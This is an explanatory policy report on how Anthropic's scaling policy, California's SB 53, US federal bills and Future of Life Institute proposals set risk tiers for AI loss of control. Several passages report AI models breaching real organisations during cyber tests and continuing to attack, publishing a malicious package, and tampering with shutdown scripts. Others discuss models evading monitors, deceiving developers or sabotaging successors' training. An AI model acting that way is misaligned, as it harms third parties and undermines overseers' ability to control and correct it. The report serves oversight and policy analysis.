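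In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. By then Anthropic had described the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the "warning sign evaluations" it had also promised in 2023. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That was accurate, but it means Anthropic revised the promise before it had to fulfill it.

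On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy.

### Arguments in place of levels

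Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has revised it several times since, and this section describes version 3.4, effective 8 July. Anthropic still uses the term "ASL" for safeguards already in place. For future models, the policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of its systems, because Anthropic found lists of required controls "overly rigid".

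The policy has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

The threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and covertly. Such a system must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's main example is a model inside an AI company that manipulates its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. Unlike Google DeepMind's ability-based levels, this threshold also considers how heavily people rely on the model and what it can access.

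Anthropic has to explain its judgements in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. These cover all of its public models and any internal ones that add significantly to the risk of misalignment or automated research, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that the model poses a significantly greater risk. Covering internal models is a strength, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which may be some time after staff begin using the model.

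The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, can also request a review.

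Frontier Safety Roadmaps contain goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to build, by 1 January 2027, a method at least as good at finding ways around its weapons safeguards as the combined participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic declared this goal complete on 6 October 2026. That goal concerns misuse. A goal more relevant to loss of control is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

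### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of fully building its own successor might increase the risk of humans losing control. The policy's threshold for automated research is meant to catch the start of that process. There are two ways to cross it:

- **Replacement:** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
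- **Dramatic acceleration:** AI progress doubles in speed, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the speed, because progress also depends on factors such as how many chips they have.

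Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant for runaway improvement. This position is coherent, but it delays the warning. If the other obstacle disappeared, progress could jump before the threshold was met.

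METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

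Because that interval includes 2, the measurement alone can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have already begun.

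Anthropic seems to have come to the same view. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company had changed its stock-market filing from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met". It also relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The article is AI-written and second-hand, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits METR's findings. If the models had already crossed the threshold in mid-July, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late.

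Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic must get outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, and its conditional promises to delay take effect. The review matters because outsiders have little other evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish's defence that publishing what was driving the acceleration would risk giving others a roadmap to go faster. This concern is fair, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's reading of data that METR itself found hard to interpret.

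### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Both ratings are judgments based on what the model can do, what it is inclined to do, where people use it and what would stop it from causing harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August between the two ratings, makes this kind of argument in eight claims. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Other claims are that the known misalignment should do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive, and that safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes would probably stop most of what remained.

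For example, Anthropic supports its claim about pervasive hidden misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, details of how it trained these models, and an assessment of how they behave. In Anthropic's view, each kind of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they make it "very unlikely".

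This depends on the evidence being reasonably independent. As an invented example, suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, and two pieces of evidence each reduce them by a factor of five. The odds fall to 1 to 20 and then to 1 to 100. But if both pieces come from tests that the model could recognise as tests, the second adds little and the odds stay near 1 to 20. A rating could therefore rise from "very low" to "low" without the model failing any test, because the testers had found a flaw that their methods shared. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that the model is more aware of evaluations than Anthropic believes, along with stronger covert capabilities and sudden changes as models grow.

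Two developments in the summer of 2026 could justify the more cautious rating for Opus 5.5. One was Anthropic's disclosure, days after it released Opus 5, that its models had broken into outside organisations, which bears on both the models' behaviour and the sandboxes meant to contain them. The other was the growing share of Anthropic's research done by its models. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision, up from none in February. About 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering. According to thezvi, the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated that AI had sped up progress by at least 1.5 times. A model that does more of the company's work has more opportunities for sabotage, even if its character has not changed.

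An argument of this kind can take in all these facts, which no single score could, but it is much harder to check. "Low" has no probability attached, so an outsider can't tell whether the estimated risk rose by half or tenfold. The August report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may help to find errors but is poor evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

### The breaches and the delays

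On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured evaluations back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

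Anthropic first emphasised its own mistake, writing in a letter to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). It later backed away from this explanation, rightly. A badly configured test explains how a model could reach a real network, but not why it kept attacking once there. A model can be out of control without having hostile goals if it pursues its assigned task without regard for whose computers it damages.

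In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had responded by halting external cyber evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) for several weeks.

The policy did not require these pauses. Its commitments to delay apply only to models past the AI research threshold, and Anthropic did not yet think it had any. Anthropic was free to pause whenever it wished and did so on its own judgement, as OpenAI did for most of its pauses that year. The policy did require Anthropic to describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards in a later Risk Report. Older versions might not have required a pause either, since they covered cases where a model's capabilities exceeded its safeguards, and a test can be misconfigured at any capability level.

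In November, Anthropic announced a longer delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before training began.

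### Is there still a top tier?

Until 2026 the policy's central commitment was unconditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current commitments depend on what competitors do. In this table, a "highly capable" model is one past the AI research threshold.

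| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
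| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a competitor that has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic considers something like this likely, and it is the case in which the public would most want a careful company to hold back. The second situation also doesn't apply if even one developer is careless, even if all the others have excellent safeguards.

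In its defence, Anthropic argues that total risk depends on the whole industry. It says that if it alone stopped, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument is much weaker against a short pause than against a long, unconditional one, as Anthropic's conduct shows. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart, but he judged that Anthropic could withstand it. Anthropic could commit in its policy to a delay of that length whenever it couldn't make its safety case, without permanently giving up the lead.

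There is also some tension with Amodei's wider case for Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competitors copy responsible practices because good recruits and customers favour companies that have them. If so, they might also copy a pause, though probably less readily, because a pause is far more burdensome than most safety practices. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

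As with Google DeepMind's security exception, every developer could rely on the same argument, and then none would stop. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

Critics disagree about the value of the old promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but objects that people had relied on its promises and that breaking them makes future agreements harder. Both views can be right, because the change made the policy a more accurate guide to what Anthropic would do but also showed that such a promise holds only as long as the company chooses to keep it.

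Crossing the AI research threshold still brings outside review and, in some circumstances, a duty to delay, so the criticism that the top tier is now empty is slightly overstated. But the tier no longer includes the most important guarantee it could offer for loss of control, which is that Anthropic will stop if it cannot show that a model is safe.

Much therefore depends on the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies McCandlish as the officer, so both decision-makers are co-founders. After the company's stock-market listing on 19 November, each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

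The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks other developers already pose. This is a useful check on that argument. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them.

NPR also quotes the IPO prospectus, which warned investors that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if it is not developed responsibly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". His promise was stronger than the one in version 3.4 because he attached no condition about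 competitors.

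## American state laws and federal proposals

California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to plan for a model that evades human control, but lets them set their own risk tiers. The law measures catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, and companies usually don't have to report a loss of control until someone has been hurt. Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026, although members had proposed mandatory testing, emergency shutdown powers and a ban on superintelligence. An unsigned proposal from November comes closest to creating a national risk scale. Under it, federal agencies would set hazard levels for loss of control.

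### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

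The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

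- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The last clause gives loss of control the same status as weapons and cyberattacks. But under SB 53, evading control counts as catastrophic only if it also threatens harm on the scale above. The law doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so a developer has to decide whether a 1% chance is enough.

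The single-incident condition also fits some losses of control badly. If copies of an escaped model did $20 million of damage at each of 100 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or a hundred. A gradual loss of control might never produce an incident.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and what safeguards it applies. It must also cover risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight, which makes it better suited to loss of control than a rule about released products would be. However, the tiers are optional, whereas the European Code requires them, and SB 53 doesn't limit how high a company can set its thresholds.

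California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A company can still weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also has an incentive to make few or vague promises, since these are harder to break.

### How much harm makes an incident reportable

SB 53 separately defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds: a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Only the last kind does not require harm.

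Suppose a model escapes its developer's servers, gets into the software that runs a chain of automated warehouses, and destroys $300 million of stock without hurting anyone. The developer doesn't have to report this as a loss of control, but would have to if a falling shelf broke one worker's wrist. If nobody is hurt but the damage exceeds $1 billion, the developer must report the incident as a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

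| Duty | Least harm before it applies | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish and follow a safety framework** | None | Large developers only |
| **Send the state summaries of risks from internal use** | None | Large developers only, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| **Report a deceptive model** | None | The deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |
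| **Report a loss of control** | One death or bodily injury | None |
| **Report a catastrophic risk come true** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident of one of the three kinds listed earlier |

The rule on deception is the most useful for catching a loss of control early, but its conditions are very open to dispute. A model that deletes part of a monitoring log during ordinary coding work would seem to qualify only if the deletion showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement first and has an obvious interest in the answer. The rule doesn't cover a model that escapes through an unmonitored security hole without deceiving anyone.

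Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so it might not cover a model that has escaped and is about to hurt someone for the first time.

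Under California's law, only large developers face penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish an anonymised annual summary, so the public may learn that a loss of control happened but not whose model was involved.

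SB 53 also protects some employees who disclose dangers, even if no one has been hurt. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. These employees may be the state's best source of information about near misses that fall outside the reporting rules.

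### New York, Illinois and California's next steps

Other states may not have copied the clause on evading control in California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine called New York's RAISE Act similar to SB 53 while RAISE was still pending, but two laws can both require safety plans and incident reports and still differ on whether they mention loss of control. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the enacted version of RAISE mentions it, and there is even less basis for a conclusion about Illinois' SB 315.

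Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. That description doesn't mention loss of control. These organisations could test for it as part of safety, but only if the standards they applied required it.

Newsom's recommendations of 18 November 2026 address loss of control much more directly. He proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

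These powers would fill some of the gaps in SB 53, because the state could act before anyone was hurt and companies could no longer rely entirely on their own thresholds. A cap on self-improvement would still require a way to measure it, and Newsom's office could use the share of research that AI does or the speed of progress. The trouble over Anthropic's threshold suggests that even a company with full access to its own data can struggle to tell when it has crossed one. The recommendations also need legislation or other state action before they bind companies.

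### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Unlike SB 53, the bill defines loss of control without any harm threshold. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 but has no minimum revenue.

Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of seven things:

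- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Only the last of the seven kinds of behaviour in Hawley and Blumenthal's definition requires harm. A customer-service chatbot that answers in Spanish after being told to use English meets the first, so the definition covers trivial faults as well as a model that disables its off switch. It would be unworkable in a law that required companies to report every case, but Hawley and Blumenthal use it to tell government testers what to look for. The testers would still have to assess the seven kinds separately, because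 the chance that a model will sometimes deviate from an instruction is close to 100% and is a poor measure of its danger.

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics. It can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

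The second part sets a bar closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence. That may be an advantage in a warning system, since the government would take notice earlier. The third part makes potential loss of control a defining feature of superintelligence. A highly intelligent system that couldn't modify itself wouldn't count, even if a few people could use it to dominate everyone else.

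The Department of Energy would have 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme. The programme would run classified tests for dangers including loss of control, deception of a system's operators, and use as a weapon. Testers would try to get around a model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those expected in the real world. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights.

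Nobody could release a covered model without meeting these obligations. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. The duty to take part would also apply to a developer that had taken steps towards a training run, which matters because a model might escape before release.

But the programme does not require models to pass its tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the tests found that the model reliably subverted shutdown. The Energy Department would give the developer a report and recommend ways to contain the model. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, possibly with licences. The plan's options for preventing or managing superintelligence would include nationalisation. The bill would therefore collect evidence that could be used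 to set risk tiers, but it would not create any. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley and Blumenthal say they want regulation to rest on empirical testing, and measuring a danger before setting limits is sensible. However, for the first year or longer, this bill would not restrict a model even if it failed badly.

### Banning superintelligence, and shutting systems down

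The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow human governments, without a testing stage first. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

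Of the bills described here, only this one makes superintelligence a prohibited top tier. Its sponsors also include systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Some existing models have tampered with shutdown scripts in experiments, so if one such episode were enough, the ban could apply to models far below superintelligence. If the ban required reliable subversion, a test would again be needed. The sponsors do not define the threshold in their summary, and it matters a great deal because violators could face prison.

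Two other members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

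The bill requires a working off switch before any damage occurs, which is close to the core of what control means. But it applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A model that escaped from a test before release could fall outside the bill for both reasons.

The test in Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). SB 53 has no such comparison. Any judgement about risk should include probability, but estimates for loss of control are very uncertain, and a company that expected its model to cure diseases could use the benefits to justify almost any risk.

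As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

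### Hazard levels on the nuclear model

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, proposes that the government define hazard levels for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set them with the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan to implement them.

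The models for this are the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far the harm from a release could spread. Both schemes require staff to take precautions before an accident. Anthropic borrowed the biosafety idea in 2023, but here the government would define the levels and the company could no longer change them.

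Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a model was being built, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do in their industries. The proposal's reason is that once an incident occurs, it is too late to prevent the harm. For loss of control, this would be a considerable improvement on testing a model just before release.

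The document is much less specific about loss of control than about the need for levels. It doesn't say how many levels there would be, what behaviour or ability would place a model in one, or at what point development must stop. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Examiners would check whether safeguards match a model's risk and protect the model from "theft and misuse", but this leaves out protection against the model itself. The penalties are clearest for military AI, so the consequences for a company with no defence contracts are uncertain.

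Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a similar framework in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write risk-based standards for dangers including loss of human control and agents that escape secure tests. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release, and companies would have to report losing control of autonomous agents. The framework names no hazard levels, but as described, it would require these reports even if no one was injured.

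After the incidents of that summer, the idea that government rather than companies should set the risk tiers gained considerable support. In a coalition letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signatories called for binding government standards and argued that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They did not propose a scale, which shows that dozens of organisations can agree on the principle more easily than on a measure.

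### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Measure | What it would do about loss of control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Requires plans for it and reports of some incidents | In force in California |
| **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act** | Compulsory federal testing | Not passed; last recorded in committee |
| **Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act** | Prohibition and a pause on advanced AI | Not law |
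| **AI Kill Switch Act** | A required off switch and federal shutdown orders | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Weighs catastrophic risk against benefits | Introduced; Trahan is revising it |
| **Cantwell's framework** | Federal standards and incident reports | An outline |
| **Federal hazard levels** | Government-set levels and safeguards | A policy document |

Bill trackers differ on the status of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* places it in the Senate Commerce Committee, while The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists hearings in the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Neither reports that it passed either chamber. All the federal bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

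The next Congress should be more receptive. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes emerging bipartisan support for ideas from kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. President Trump is a serious obstacle. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers companies to police themselves, as in the voluntary accord he signed with six company leaders in September.

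According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill generally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which means four Republicans if every Democrat supports it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, again with every Democrat in support. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard. He sees some signs of much larger majorities for incident reporting and kill switches, so these may have a better chance than a ban or a full set of hazard levels.

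### Should the law measure harm or hazard?

The best argument for a harm threshold is that a court can apply it. Judges and juries already count deaths and put a value on destroyed property, and they can do both without understanding how a model evades a monitor. They may still have to decide whether the model "materially contributed" to the damage, but they are used to deciding questions of cause. A company also knows in advance which outcomes the law treats as catastrophic.

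Such a threshold has an effect before anyone dies, because SB 53 requires companies to anticipate harms of that size and prepare for them. But until the harm occurs, a court has little except a company's own thresholds to judge the company by. If a company sets a threshold very high, the state can check whether the company followed it, but SB 53 provides no better threshold for the state to impose.

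Waiting for damage before acting is also more harmful for loss of control than for most dangers. A factory that pollutes a river can pay for the clean-up and change its methods, but in a severe loss of control, people may be unable to stop the system causing the harm, so a later penalty won't help them. Most evidence about milder cases comes from escapes that injured nobody, and a rule that requires reports only after an injury misses many of them.

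Hazard levels can require precautions before any of this happens, but someone has to decide what the levels measure. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no equivalent measure of a model's ability to escape control. Suppose one model can complete research projects that take an expert 50 hours but is easily caught when it cheats, while another manages only 10-hour projects but regularly evades its monitors. The first would rank higher on a scale of automated research and the second on a scale of stealth. The agencies would have to choose between these scales or combine them, and a model might recognise that it is being tested.

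*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) offers a partial answer from export controls. The government has long published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish a rough screen based on computing power or capability, and use secret methods to test the models above it. Companies would know when they faced a review, but would find it harder to train a model to pass the exact tests. The comparison works better for the screen than for the level itself, because a company can't look up whether its model is hiding something the way it can look up the length of a key.

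The lack of an agreed measure is a better reason to make the first levels simple and easy to revise than to have none. Agencies could list several warning signs, any one of which would place a model in a higher level, as METR did in its sample tier for sabotage. This approach would sometimes impose expensive safeguards on a harmless model, and companies could fairly complain. But leaving a dangerous model with too few safeguards seems considerably worse. Six months is enough for a first attempt, but the agencies would need to keep revising the levels.

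Hazard levels therefore seem the better basis for deciding when a developer must add safeguards or stop, with harm thresholds kept for liability and the heaviest penalties. Until agencies set those levels, legislators could require reports of any unauthorised escape from a developer's control, even if nobody was hurt. The law would need to define escape but would not need a scale of ability, and agencies could test their first hazard levels against the reported cases.

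## Proposals that make AGI and superintelligence the top tier

Some proposals put the most advanced AI in the top risk tier regardless of how it has behaved so far. The Future of Life Institute would allow AGI only with a mathematical proof that people can control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. A proposed framework convention would confine very risky systems to one international laboratory. Nobody can test for superintelligence before building it, so all three proposals rely on indirect measures such as computing power or an estimate of risk.

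### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), AGI also stands for "Autonomous General Intelligence". The institute grades a system by counting how many of three properties it has to a high degree:

- **Autonomy:** the system performs tasks with many steps, or takes complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify.
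- **Generality:** it has a wide range of uses, can do things its developers did not specifically train it to do, and learns new tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4 qualifies.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, qualifies.

The count sets the first four tiers, and computing power sets the last.

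| Tier | What places a system there | Before training | Before deployment | The institute's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RT0** | None of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| **RT1** | One property | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities | AlphaFold, GPT-3 |
| **RT2** | Two properties | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit | o3 |
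| **RT3** | All three (AGI) | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal proof that the system is controllable, secure and resistant to misuse, with a kill switch nobody can remove | None |
| **RT4** | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited | None |

AlphaFold is better than any person at its one task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could attempt almost any task but was often wrong. OpenAI's o3 was just as general and could answer science questions at PhD level, which put it in RT2.

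The institute worries about the combination because, until now, only humans have had all three properties. A machine that had them could replace people instead of assisting them, and could copy and improve itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, argues in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his book-length essay Keep The Future Human, that competition would also lead to passive loss of control. A chief executive whose rivals let AGI make faster and better decisions will feel forced to do the same, until people only click "yes" to approve what the AGI decides.

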